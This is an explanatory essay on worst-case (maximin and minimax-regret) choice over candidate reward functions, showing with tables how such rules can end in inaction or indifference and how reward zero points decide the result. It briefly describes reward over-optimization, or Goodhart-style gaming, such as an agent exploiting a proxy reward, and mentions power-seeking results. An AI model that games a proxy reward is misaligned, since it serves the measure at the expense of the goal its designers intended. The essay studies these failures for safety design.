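# Why worst-case choice over candidate reward functions ends in inaction or indifference

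## Choosing an action when the reward function is uncertain

Worst-case choice under uncertainty means taking the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Statisticians developed the method around the middle of the twentieth century, and engineers use it for plans that must hold up when their model of the world is wrong. In AI safety, the uncertainty can be about the goal itself. Some AI systems act to raise a numerical score given by a reward function, and their designers are often unsure what that function should reward. One cautious approach is to give the system several candidate reward functions and have it choose the action whose lowest score across them is highest. The system then avoids actions that score terribly on even one candidate. It may also do nothing, or rate every action the same, because a candidate that gives low enough scores can determine every comparison by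 itself.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, describe it as a set of states connected by chance. An agent in some state picks an action, the environment draws the next state at random with probabilities that depend on the state and the action, and the agent collects a reward. The reward function, R, is the rule that fixes the size of each reward. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a policy is the total reward that it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less:

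$$V(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\bigr]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that R gives for the agent's move from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The best policy for a given R is the one with the highest value, so changing R alone can change which policy is best.

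Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that one can learn how the world behaves by watching it, but nobody can observe a reward function directly unless success has a simple, objective measure. People are bad at turning their sense of good and bad into exact numbers, and whoever specifies the reward function must do so for every state and action. It is also easy to confuse what is good in itself with what is good because it leads to something else. For example, if a designer rewards a self-driving car for reaching petrol stations because a full tank makes long trips possible, the car may stay at a station instead of making those trips.

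Goodhart's law is the name for this kind of failure, in which a measure that tracks a goal well enough in ordinary use stops tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. For example, call centre staff who are paid per call closed soon start cutting calls short. The gap between the measure and the goal tends to grow as optimization gets stronger, so a mistake in R that would hardly matter for a weak system can matter a great deal for a strong one.

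A designer who suspects such a mistake can keep several candidate reward functions instead of settling on one. Regan and Boutilier let the set reflect what the designer currently knows from limits a user has stated, answers to questions about preferences, and inferences from the user's behaviour. Each candidate is called a reward hypothesis, and the hypotheses that the decision rule takes into account form the admitted set. Lutz and colleagues also let the candidates differ in how the world responds to actions, but here only the reward function varies.

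In this example, a system has three available actions. N is the null action, which counts as doing nothing, such as staying in place, shutting down or refusing. A and B are actions that do something. The admitted set contains two reward hypotheses, R1 and R2.

| Action | Value under R1 | Value under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 5 |

The system would take A if it knew R1 was correct and B if it knew R2 was correct, but it does not know which is correct. Each number is a value in the sense above, a long-run expected total, so N, A and B could equally be complete policies.

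### The case against averaging

The textbook answer is to assign a probability to each hypothesis and take the action with the highest average value. Let p be the probability of R1. Then A averages 12p − 2 and B averages 5 − p, so A has the higher average when p is above 7/13, or about 0.54. At p = 0.5 the system takes B, which averages 4.5 against 4 for A. At p = 0.6 it takes A, which averages 5.2 against 4.4 for B. The choice therefore depends on p, and the designer may have no way to justify a particular value for it.

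Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The chooser can list the possibilities but has no trustworthy probabilities for them. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) wrote that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior distribution (probabilities that hold before any evidence comes in) exists, and that where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. He thought a worst-case solution was generally reasonable in such cases. Reward hypotheses fit his description well, because there is no long run of similar designers in which R1 turned out to be correct 54 times in a hundred.

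Goodhart's law is another reason to distrust the average. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that a weighted average of several not-quite-right reward functions is itself a not-quite-right reward function, so we should expect a strong optimizer to break it too. Averaging discourages the system from doing something terrible under one hypothesis for a small gain under another, but only weakly. Suppose a wide search finds another action worth 1,000 under R1 and −500 under R2. At even odds it averages 250, and the system takes it. A more capable search will find more such actions. The essay estimates that the correct hypothesis needs more than half of the total weight to be guaranteed any influence on the choice, because an outcome may score high enough under all the other hypotheses to outweigh the worst possible score under the correct one.

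One commenter replied that this holds only where the value under the correct hypothesis is roughly proportional to the resources that serve it. If that value drops steeply once something essential is missing, the average will tend to protect the essential thing. That seems right, and it means that the danger depends on the shape of the hypotheses as well as their weights. The essay does not recommend worst-case choice either, and leans towards limiting how hard a system optimizes. The worry still lends a worst-case rule some support, since under such a rule no gain under R1 can make up for a disaster under R2. Bayesians, who hold that a rational chooser always has some probabilities to average with, have a reply that comes up again with the proposed changes to the rule.

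### Maximin

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, made the worst case central to decision theory. According to a biography on the University of St Andrews website, his first paper on the decision problem already contained the principle of minimizing the maximum risk, where risk means expected loss. Opinions differ about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games, but Wald's book does interpret a decision problem as a game between two players with exactly opposed interests, in which one picks the decision and the other picks the state of the world.

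Put gains in place of losses and the rule becomes maximin: choose the action whose lowest value over the admitted set is highest. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the admitted set and $V(a,R)$ for the value of action $a$ under hypothesis $R$, the choice is

$$a_{\text{maximin}}\in\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}V(a,R)$$

The formula first finds each action's lowest value across the hypotheses, then selects the action for which that value is highest. In the table, the lowest value is 0 for N, −2 for A (under R2), and 4 for B (under R1), so maximin selects B.

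A's score of 10 under R1 did not affect this choice, and maximin would still choose B if that score were 10,000. This is the protection that someone worried about Goodhart's law wants, but the drawback is that the rule ignores everything about an action except its lowest score.

Lutz and colleagues observe that planning methods for uncertain MDPs have mostly adopted maximin. Convenience is part of the reason. Regan and Boutilier explain that a planner can solve for maximin one stage at a time. They doubt that this would work for regret, because it would let the imaginary opponent switch to a new reward function at every stage, making the opponent too strong.

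### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage took up Wald's theory in a 1951 article and treated it more fully in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; revised edition, Savage 1972). There he measures an act by its "loss", which is the income a person could have had by knowing the true state for certain, minus the income the act brings. Some of his contemporaries wanted to call this quantity "regret", and that name stuck, although Savage resisted it because it sounded emotional to him and suggested that the chooser would eventually find out what he had missed.

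For reward hypotheses, the regret of an action under one hypothesis is the best available action's value minus the chosen action's value, both under that hypothesis. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the action whose largest regret over the admitted set is smallest:

$$\text{Regret}(a,R)=\max_{b}V(b,R)-V(a,R)$$

$$a_{\text{regret}}\in\arg\min_{a}\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\text{Regret}(a,R)$$

The best action under R1 is A, worth 10, and the best action under R2 is B, worth 5. An action's regret under either reward function is the best action's value under that function minus its own.

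| Action | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| A | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The smallest of the largest regrets is 6, so minimax regret also chooses B. Regan and Boutilier explain that this guarantees no other choice would have beaten B by more than 6 in expected value, whichever reward hypothesis is correct. They also note that, unlike maximin, minimax regret penalizes an action under a hypothesis only if some alternative does better under that same hypothesis. A low value therefore doesn't count against an action if every other action does just as badly.

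Wald stated his rule in terms of loss and discussed Savage's regret version only in conversation, where he was, by Savage's account, tentatively sympathetic. The two versions coincide in the problems Wald thought typical, because his book assigns zero loss to a correct decision. When the best action under every hypothesis is worth zero, an action's value is the negative of its regret. This is not true of the table, where the best values are 10 and 5. Where the versions differ, Savage thought maximin untenable because someone who follows it may disregard even free evidence. A section below discusses this objection.

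Savage defended minimax regret more cautiously. If an adviser urges a different act on the strength of long experience or a broker's tip, he wrote, the person who follows the rule can answer that the most he can lose by his own choice is known and modest, which the adviser cannot promise. Savage thought this answer fairly good even for someone who has probabilities, so long as they are vague and the guaranteed maximum loss is small next to what other acts put at risk. Outside those conditions the rule can look silly. His example was an even-money bet that American cars would have given up the internal combustion engine by 1970. Under minimax regret, the person should toss a coin over whether to accept, though nearly everyone at the time would have happily bet against it. In the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics of his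 day. Regan and Boutilier say that he suggested the criterion without endorsing it.

The coin in that example is part of the theory. Wald and Savage both let the chooser randomize, and Savage illustrates the idea with a library customer who tosses a coin between two detective stories. If the table allowed randomizing, maximin would take A with probability 1/13 and B otherwise, which raises the worst expected value from 4 to about 4.46. Minimax regret would take A with probability 6/13 and reduce the largest expected regret from 6 to about 3.23. Lutz and colleagues rule out such mixtures, mainly to keep the search for a policy manageable. Even with that restriction, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The table also leaves out mixtures, for simplicity, and treats N, A and B as the only choices.

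On those terms, both rules select B. B is better than N under both hypotheses, so nobody who accepts them has a reason to do nothing. Whether the rules agree depends on which hypotheses are admitted. The following sections add hypotheses to this table.

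## Three ways maximin stops telling options apart

Maximin chose B from the table of N, A and B. Adding one hypothesis to the admitted set can undo that choice, even if the hypothesis is implausible, because maximin doesn't weight hypotheses by likelihood. Depending on the new hypothesis's values, maximin may rate every action the same, rank actions by the new hypothesis alone, or choose the null action.

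Let $m(a)$ stand for the lowest value of action $a$, the number that maximin compares:

$$m(a)=\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}V(a,R)$$

Adding a hypothesis can lower $m(a)$ or leave it alone, but can never raise it.

### A shared disaster makes the actions tie

Suppose the designer adds a hypothesis D under which every action is worth −100.

| Action | R1 | R2 | D | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
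| A | 10 | −2 | −100 | −100 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −100 | −100 |

If hypothesis D is correct, the outcome is terrible whatever the system does. Maximin scores all the options the same because D is the worst case for each of them, though one might expect a hypothesis that favors no option to drop out of the comparison.

All actions tie under maximin when D gives every action the same value $c$ and no hypothesis gives any action a value below $c$. Since D is in the set, the worst-case value $m(a)$ is at most $c$ for every action. Since no hypothesis gives a value below $c$, $m(a)$ is also at least $c$. Hence $m(a)=c$ for every action.

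If A were worth −150 under R2, the second condition would fail for A and maximin would reject it, but N and B would still tie at −100. So when options share a disaster, maximin can still reject actions that risk something worse, but it can't rank the rest. It can't prefer B to N, although B is better under R1 and R2 and no worse under D.

Any reward function that assigns the same reward to every state and action gives every policy the same value. If the reward is −10 at every step and γ is 0.9, every policy has value −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100. D could be such a function.

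Actions can also tie without a shared disaster, but this kind of tie is weaker because randomizing can raise the lowest value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions and two reward functions. One function gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Each action has a lowest value of 0, so they tie. But a system that takes each action half the time gets an average reward of 1/2 per step whichever function is correct. Randomizing also helps with avoidable disasters. If A is worth −100 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, and B is the reverse, an even mixture has a lowest value of −50. Under D, every mixture is still worth −100, so randomizing doesn't help.

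Even if every action is disastrous under some hypothesis, the actions therefore tie only if their worst-case values are equal. If the system can randomize, a tie also requires that no mixture of actions has a better worst-case value.

### One bleak hypothesis decides alone

Now replace D with a hypothesis H that is almost the same, except that N does one point better.

| Action | R1 | R2 | H | Lowest value |
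|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 0 | 0 | −99 | −99 |
| A | 10 | −2 | −100 | −100 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −100 | −100 |

Maximin selects N by one point. B could be worth 10,000 under both R1 and R2 and the rule would still select N.

The simplest condition for this is that every action has a lower value under H than under any other hypothesis. Then $m(a)=V(a,H)$ for every action, and maximin reduces to choosing the best action under H. A weaker condition is sufficient, though. Let $h$ be the best action under H, and suppose only that no other hypothesis gives $h$ a lower value than H does. Then for any other action $b$,

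$$m(b)\le V(b,H)\le V(h,H)=m(h)$$

so $h$ is a maximin choice. In the table, this requires only that N be worth at least −99 under R1 and R2. A could be worth −500 under R2 and the result would be the same. Randomizing doesn't help here either, because no mixture can be worth more under H than the best single action.

H leads to inaction only because N does best under it. If A were worth −99 under H and every other option −100, maximin would select A.

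Mechanisms like D matter in practice even though exact ties between estimated values are rare, because a near-tie is a case of H. Suppose the system estimates the values under D as −100.00 for N, −99.99 for A and −100.02 for B. All three are far below the values under R1 and R2, so maximin compares the options by their values under D and picks A by a margin of 0.01. If the estimates are accurate only to within half a point, that choice is the result of estimation error.

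The small difference might also be real. In that case A is the best action if D is correct, and a defender of maximin can say the rule is working as intended. But the rule will give up any amount under the other hypotheses to gain that difference. Suppose we return to the original D, where every action is worth exactly −100, and add an action that is worth −50 under both R1 and R2 but, if D is correct, has a one-in-a-million chance of raising the value to 0. Its value under D is −99.9999, so maximin selects it. Compared with B, that choice loses 54 points under R1 and 55 under R2.

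A single hypothesis also determines the choice in the ordinary case where users give a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each state and action, as in the systems Regan and Boutilier study. A policy's value is the sum of these rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. Because the weights are never negative, setting every reward to its lower bound gives every policy its lowest possible value, so that reward function plays the part of H. Maximin treats the lower bounds as the true rewards and ignores the upper bounds. Given one action with a reward between 2 and 3 and another with a reward between 1 and 100, it repeatedly chooses the first.

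If the user can say only that every reward lies between −1 and 1, the function that gives −1 everywhere is worst for every policy. At γ = 0.9, every policy then has a lowest value of −10, so they all tie. This argument needs the bounds to be independent of each other. If the user also says, for example, that two rewards add up to at least 1, there may be no single function that is worst for every policy.

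When the system can randomize, one reward function sets the maximin value in a wider class of cases. Grand-Clément proves that for a closed and bounded set of reward functions that also contains every weighted average of its members,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}V(\pi,r)=\min_{r}\max_{\pi}V(\pi,r)$$

The left side is the highest value that a policy can guarantee. The right side is the lowest of the best achievable values under each reward function. So under some reward function in the set, even the best policy achieves only the maximin value, and the maximin policy is one of the best policies for that function. Adding the averages of R1 and R2 to the set changes nothing for maximin, because an average is never below both of its parts. For R1 and R2, the reward function that limits the best policy to the maximin value is the average that puts weight 7/13 on R1. Under it, A and B are both worth about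 4.46, the value that the best mixture of A and B guaranteed.

*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) has a similar result in control theory, where a controller knows only that a fixed drift lies in some interval. The proof for the worst-case value evaluates the problem at the single drift closest to zero.

A single reward function can set the value without causing a problem. For example, the average of R1 and R2 is a sensible compromise, and a system that plans for it still takes both into account. Under H, however, the compromise puts all its weight on one hypothesis.

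### The null action is worth zero under every hypothesis

Designers who want a cautious system often measure reward relative to the result of doing nothing, so N is worth 0 under every hypothesis and $m(N)=0$. Another action beats N only if it is worth more than 0 under every hypothesis, and it ties with N if its lowest value is 0. It loses if it is worth less than 0 under even one hypothesis, so N is the only maximin choice exactly when every other action is worse than N under at least one hypothesis.

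In the original table B was worth more than 0 under both hypotheses, so it won. Adding the reverse of R1 changes this.

| Action | R1 | R2 | −R1 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −4 | −4 |

A forum post proposed worst-case choice as a way to build low-impact AI. It set the expected value of shutting down to 0 under each utility function, its counterpart to a reward hypothesis. The system would then take an action only if its expected value was at least 0 under every utility function in the set. The post noted that if the set contained both some function v and its negative −v, the system might be unable to do anything except shut down.

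An action's value under −v is the negative of its value under v, so the lower of the two is $-|v(a)|$, which is never above 0. Adding hypotheses can only lower the minimum. No action can therefore beat N, though an action can tie with it if its value is exactly 0 under v and at least 0 under all the other hypotheses. The same is true of mixtures, because a mixture also has opposite values under v and −v.

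Maximin can lead to inaction even without a full reversal. Suppose the third hypothesis, instead of −R1, is one under which A is worth 3 and B is worth −0.01. The system rejects A because it is worth −2 under R2, and B because it is worth −0.01 under the new hypothesis. It therefore does nothing, although B is worth 4 and 5 under the other two hypotheses. Any loss, however small, is enough to rule out an action, and a different hypothesis can rule out each one.

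Randomizing does help in this weaker case. A system that takes A with probability 0.3 and B otherwise can expect 5.8 under R1, 2.9 under R2 and about 0.89 under the third hypothesis, all better than doing nothing. By Grand-Clément's result, N remains a best worst-case choice when mixtures are allowed only if some weighting of the hypotheses gives every action an average of 0 or less. Equal weights do this for v and −v, since every action then averages exactly 0.

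*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) has an economic example with the same structure, which illustrates Dow and Werlang's 1992 argument about why some people stay out of the stock market. An asset will turn out to be worth either 1 or −1. A trader can buy up to one unit at the current price, sell up to one unit short (sell it without owning it), or do neither. Suppose the trader considers every probability from 1/4 to 3/4 that the asset will be worth 1, so its expected worth is anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. At a price of 0.4, buying one unit gains 0.1 on average under the most favorable probability and loses 0.9 under the least favorable. Selling one unit short gains 0.9 in the best case and loses 0.1 in the worst. A maximin trader does neither, because not trading guarantees 0, and the same holds at every price between −0.5 and 0.5. A trader who used a single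 probability would be content to stay out at only one price, the asset's expected worth.

Greinecker and Kuzmics then show that this abstention disappears if the trader has to choose a limit order, an instruction fixed in advance about how much to buy or sell at each price. In a simplified version of their argument, the price will be −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability and gives no information about the asset's value. Buying at −0.4 has a worst-case expected result of −0.1, and so does selling at 0.4, so a maximin trader who considers each trade separately makes neither. But the plan "buy at −0.4 and sell at 0.4" has an expected gain of 0.4 whether the asset is worth 1 or −1, because the asset's value cancels out across the two equally likely trades, leaving half the difference in price. In their own example, any order that leaves some range of prices untraded is strictly worse than an order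 that buys below some cut-off and sells above it.

The same thing can happen with reward hypotheses. A system that applies maximin to each action separately may refuse them all, even though a policy made up of the same actions would be better than doing nothing under every hypothesis. No such policy exists when the set contains both v and −v, because any policy that gains under one loses under the other.

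This mechanism also depends on N being certain. In *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022), investors who already carry a risk they can't hedge stop abstaining, because staying out of the market no longer gives them certainty. In the last table, if N were worth −6 under R2, maximin would select B, whose lowest value is −4. Whether N should be 0 under every hypothesis depends on how the designer chooses each function's zero point, which the next section covers.

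### A tie does not select the null action

Under −R1, maximin leads to paralysis, as people who worry about it often say, because N has the highest worst-case value and the system does nothing. Under D, all the actions tie, so the rule is indifferent and something outside it has to pick one. That might be the order in which the software lists the options, a random draw, or a habit left over from training. There is no particular reason for any of these to favour N, so the result need not be paralysis.

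To see the difference, add an action C that is worth −80 under R1, −90 under R2 and −100 under both D and H.

| Hypothesis added to R1 and R2 | m(N) | m(A) | m(B) | m(C) | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | 4 | −90 | B |
| D | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | Any of the four |
| H | −99 | −100 | −100 | −100 | N |
| −R1 | 0 | −10 | −4 | −90 | N |

C is terrible under both of the original hypotheses, so maximin easily rejects it until D is added, after which it ranks C equal to every other option. A designer who added D to make the system more careful would remove maximin's protection, at least against anything no worse than −100.

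If a system predictably does nothing, its designer will probably notice that it is useless. An indifferent system might do anything, but it may look fine for a long time because the outside tie-breaker happens to pick sensible actions, and then pick C. Later sections cover tie-breaking rules, which can fix this particular case, and whether doing nothing is itself safe.

### What the admitted set has to contain

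A designer who writes down a handful of plausible goals has little reason to include a reward function that gives the same reward for everything, because it doesn't describe a goal. There is also little reason to include the exact opposite of a goal already on the list. A short handwritten list will therefore probably avoid D and the pair v and −v. It can still contain something like H, and it can easily contain two goals that conflict so much that maximin rejects the options that score well under either one.

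Sets of reward functions that a system infers from human behaviour are more of a problem. Inferring someone's reward function from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the person is. The observer has to infer both the reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

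Three explanations perfectly fit the behavior of someone who drinks coffee every morning. She may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes. She may dislike it and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Or her reward function may be 0 for everything, and her planner may make her drink coffee regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and find that some of these explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so −R is about as simple as R. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people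 want, or about how they go wrong, that observation alone can't supply.

A system that admits every simple hypothesis consistent with behaviour will have both R and −R in its set. If doing nothing is worth 0 under R, it is also worth 0 under −R. Any action worth more than 0 under one is worth less than 0 under the other, so under maximin no action can beat doing nothing. The set will also contain constant reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann let rewards range from −1 to 1, so one of these functions assigns the lowest possible value, −1, to everything, and every policy then ties under maximin. The designer therefore gets indifference if the constant functions stay in the set and inaction if they are removed.

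Assuming that the person is perfectly rational doesn't solve the problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that a reward function always fits the observations if it makes every policy optimal in the situation where the person was observed. In a new situation, that function may still favour some policies over others, by an amount that grows with the size of its rewards. If that size has no limit, then in some problems every policy can fall infinitely far short of the best one. This shortfall is called regret, so unlimited rewards can stop a regret criterion from telling policies apart, just as they can with maximin.

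*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a robot that gets a high reward signal for standing in the shower. That signal may be wrong and the shower worthless, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the signal for cakes may be the faulty one. The paper proves that when the true reward can be any function from states to numbers between 0 and 1, every policy has high worst-case regret. Maximin doesn't help choose between policies either, because the set includes the function that is 0 everywhere. Since 0 is the lowest possible value, every policy ties with a worst case of 0.

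The same paper narrows the set by assuming that the designers know the reward signal is correct in some states, called trusted states here, and that at most a fixed number of the other states have a faulty signal. Maximin can then tell options apart again. If the robot can stay in a trusted state with a reward of 0.3 per step, maximin prefers that to staying in any one of the other states, which guarantees nothing. Now suppose that at most one of the other states has a faulty signal, and that two of them show a reward of 1. A robot that divides its time equally between those two gets at least 0.5 per step, because at least one of the signals is right, so maximin would choose that policy instead. This choice depends on the limit on faulty signals, which has to be assumed because it can't be inferred from the reward signal itself.

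### Broader sets and more capable agents

When N is worth 0 under every hypothesis, adding hypotheses makes maximin more likely to choose inaction. Each new hypothesis can lower the other actions' worst-case values but never raise them, while N's stays at 0. If maximin already chooses N, it will keep choosing N however many hypotheses the designer adds.

*Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) gives a threshold for this for an investor who considers every model within some distance of a reference model. If an asset's price allows no guaranteed profit, not trading is always the robust choice beyond some finite distance. If the price does allow a guaranteed profit, the threshold is infinite, so no amount of doubt would stop the investor from trading. A guaranteed profit is the financial version of an action that beats N under every hypothesis.

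A tie, by contrast, can disappear when the set grows. Suppose D is in the set and the designer adds a hypothesis under which A is worth −140 and the other actions −150. Maximin then picks A, because the choice now depends on the new, bleaker hypothesis. The tie is sure to survive any addition only if rewards have a lowest possible value and the set includes the function that assigns it everywhere.

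Increasing capability by adding options, while the admitted set stays the same, can never lower the highest guaranteed value, since every old option is still available. If B beats N, then adding options can't make N win. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result: states with "more options" have more of what it calls POWER, which is roughly how well an agent can do from a state on average over many reward functions. But maximin judges an action by the hypothesis under which it does worst, and the average can rise without any improvement under that hypothesis. If the set contains v and −v, no added option can beat N. If the set contains D, a new option worth even slightly more than −100 under D breaks the tie and wins, provided that it is also worth more than −100 under R1 and R2.

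But the admitted set probably won't stay the same, because a more capable system can consider more hypotheses. It can also foresee more of each action's effects, so an action that a weaker system rated at exactly 0 under some hypothesis may turn out to be worth −0.01, which is enough for maximin to choose N. There doesn't seem to be a general argument about whether these changes outweigh the benefit of extra options. They should when the set contains close opposites, because extra options can't help much there.

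The claim that every action is disastrous under some hypothesis also has to cover inaction. The abstract of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns that eliminating a worst-case scenario can impose high risks and costs, destroy large benefits, or create uncertain risks of its own. If doing nothing (N) can also be disastrous, N is not worth 0 under every hypothesis, and maximin chooses it only if its disaster is smaller than the others'. So the two complaints about maximin, that it always does nothing and that it can't distinguish between options, generally rest on different assumptions about N.

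A hypothesis under which the system's actions make no difference can fit either assumption. If it assigns −100 to every action, N, A and B all tie. If reward is measured relative to the result of doing nothing, it assigns 0 to every action. Maximin then rejects A, which gets −2 under R2, and leaves N and B tied at 0.

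## How the zero point of each reward function decides the result

As the last section showed, maximin treats a hypothesis that gives every action −100 differently from one that gives every action 0, although neither favours any action. Similarly, when a hypothesis does rank the actions, adding a constant to all its values can change maximin's choice even though the ranking stays the same.

Take the original table and subtract 20 from every value under R1.

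| Action | R1 minus 20 | R2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| A | −10 | −2 | −10 |
| B | −16 | 5 | −16 |

Under R1, A is still 6 points better than B, and B is still 4 points better than N. R2 is unchanged. But maximin now selects A instead of B, because every action has its lowest value under R1, so the choice depends only on R1.

If the designer subtracts 6 from R1, A and B tie, and if the designer subtracts more, A wins. Adding 7 to R2 also makes A win, while subtracting 20 from both reward functions changes nothing. The choice between A and B therefore depends on how much more the designer subtracts from R1 than from R2, and A wins when that difference exceeds 6. No constants can make N win, because B is better than N under both hypotheses.

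A designer could shift a reward function's zero point without noticing. At γ = 0.9, subtracting 2 from the reward at every step lowers the value of every policy by 20.

### Why data leave the constants open

Many systems learn a reward function from comparisons, in which people pick the better of two responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use the standard model of such data, the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

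$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If the rewards of A and B are 10 and 4, A wins the comparison with probability 0.998. The probability is the same if the rewards are −10 and −16, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish these two reward functions. When people only compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing any of the comparison probabilities.

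Observed behaviour doesn't fix the zero point either. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), behaviour determines rewards only up to an arbitrary choice of value function. Even in a favourable case, where the observer watches two agents who share a simple quadratic reward function, the observer can't tell whether a constant has been added to the reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a broader family of changes that behaviour can't reveal. Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, almost all of these additions cancel:

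$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy that starts in $s_0$ loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy is still the best, and an observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell that anything changed. A shaping function with $\Phi(s_0)=20$ would give R1 the values in the first column of the table above.

Subtracting 2 from every reward can change how the options rank if shutting down ends the task and leaves the reward at 0 from then on. The deduction then applies to A and B but not to N. Under R1, N would be worth 0 and A would be worth −10, which reverses their order. Someone who watches when a person chooses to stop can therefore learn something about reward levels, but only about the value of continuing relative to stopping.

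Skalse and colleagues argue that this ambiguity matters only if reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to different results when they are used. Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless in the most common use, planning with a single reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats such constants as a matter of units, and calls the difference between rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) irrelevant. It proposes a standard form that sets the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, and turns any constant reward function into zeros.

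That standard form would be a bad choice for maximin. It turns a constant function into all zeros, which gives every policy the lowest possible score. If the admitted set includes even one constant function, every policy therefore ties, as in the example of the robot in the shower. This happens even if the constant function originally had nothing to do with disaster.

A cautious method's choice can depend on where each reward function sets its zero point once the method compares different reward functions. A method that uses only one can be cautious without this dependence. One such method subtracts from a single learned reward a penalty that depends on the policy and not on the reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that centring the learned reward, which shifts it without changing the gaps between actions, does not change this method's choice. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate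 Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine several learned reward models: averaging them, taking the lowest reward at every step, or subtracting from the average a penalty proportional to the variance, which measures how much the models disagree.

If R1 and R2 were two such models, subtracting 20 from R1 would lower the average for both A and B by 10, so the choice based on the average would not change. But the variance would fall from 36 to 16 for A and rise from 0.25 to 110.25 for B, shifting most of the penalty from A to B. Both cautious methods therefore require the models to share a zero point, because otherwise the differences between their scores are not meaningful.

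### A common formula

Several decision rules that look different on paper are the same rule with different zero points. Each one picks the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\bigl[V(\pi,R)-c(R)\bigr]$$

where $c(R)$ is the reference value, the amount that the rule subtracts from every value under R before comparing hypotheses. It can differ between hypotheses but not between policies. If $c(R)$ goes up by 20 whenever all the values under R go up by 20, the two changes cancel and constants stop mattering. A reference of zero doesn't move with R, so it gives no such protection.

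| Reference value | c(R1) | c(R2) | Lowest score of N | Lowest score of A | Lowest score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | B |
| Value of N | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | B |
| Value of A | 10 | −2 | −10 | 0 | −6 | A |
| Value of B | 4 | 5 | −5 | −7 | 0 | B |
| Best achievable value | 10 | 5 | −10 | −7 | −6 | B |

The first row is plain maximin. The second row has the same scores only because N is worth 0 under both hypotheses. Subtracting 20 from R1 changes the choice to A when the reference is zero, but the choice is still B when the reference is N, because N's value under R1 also falls by 20.

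With N as the reference, the rule chooses inaction whenever every other action is worse than N under at least one hypothesis, as happened when the set included −R1. A later section covers whether inaction should be the reference.

In the third row, A is the reference, so it scores 0 by definition. B loses 6 points relative to A under R1, and its gain of 7 under R2 can't make up for that, so A wins. Any action wins when it is the reference, provided that every other action is worse than it under at least one hypothesis. Someone who is free to pick the reference can therefore justify any such action as the cautious choice.

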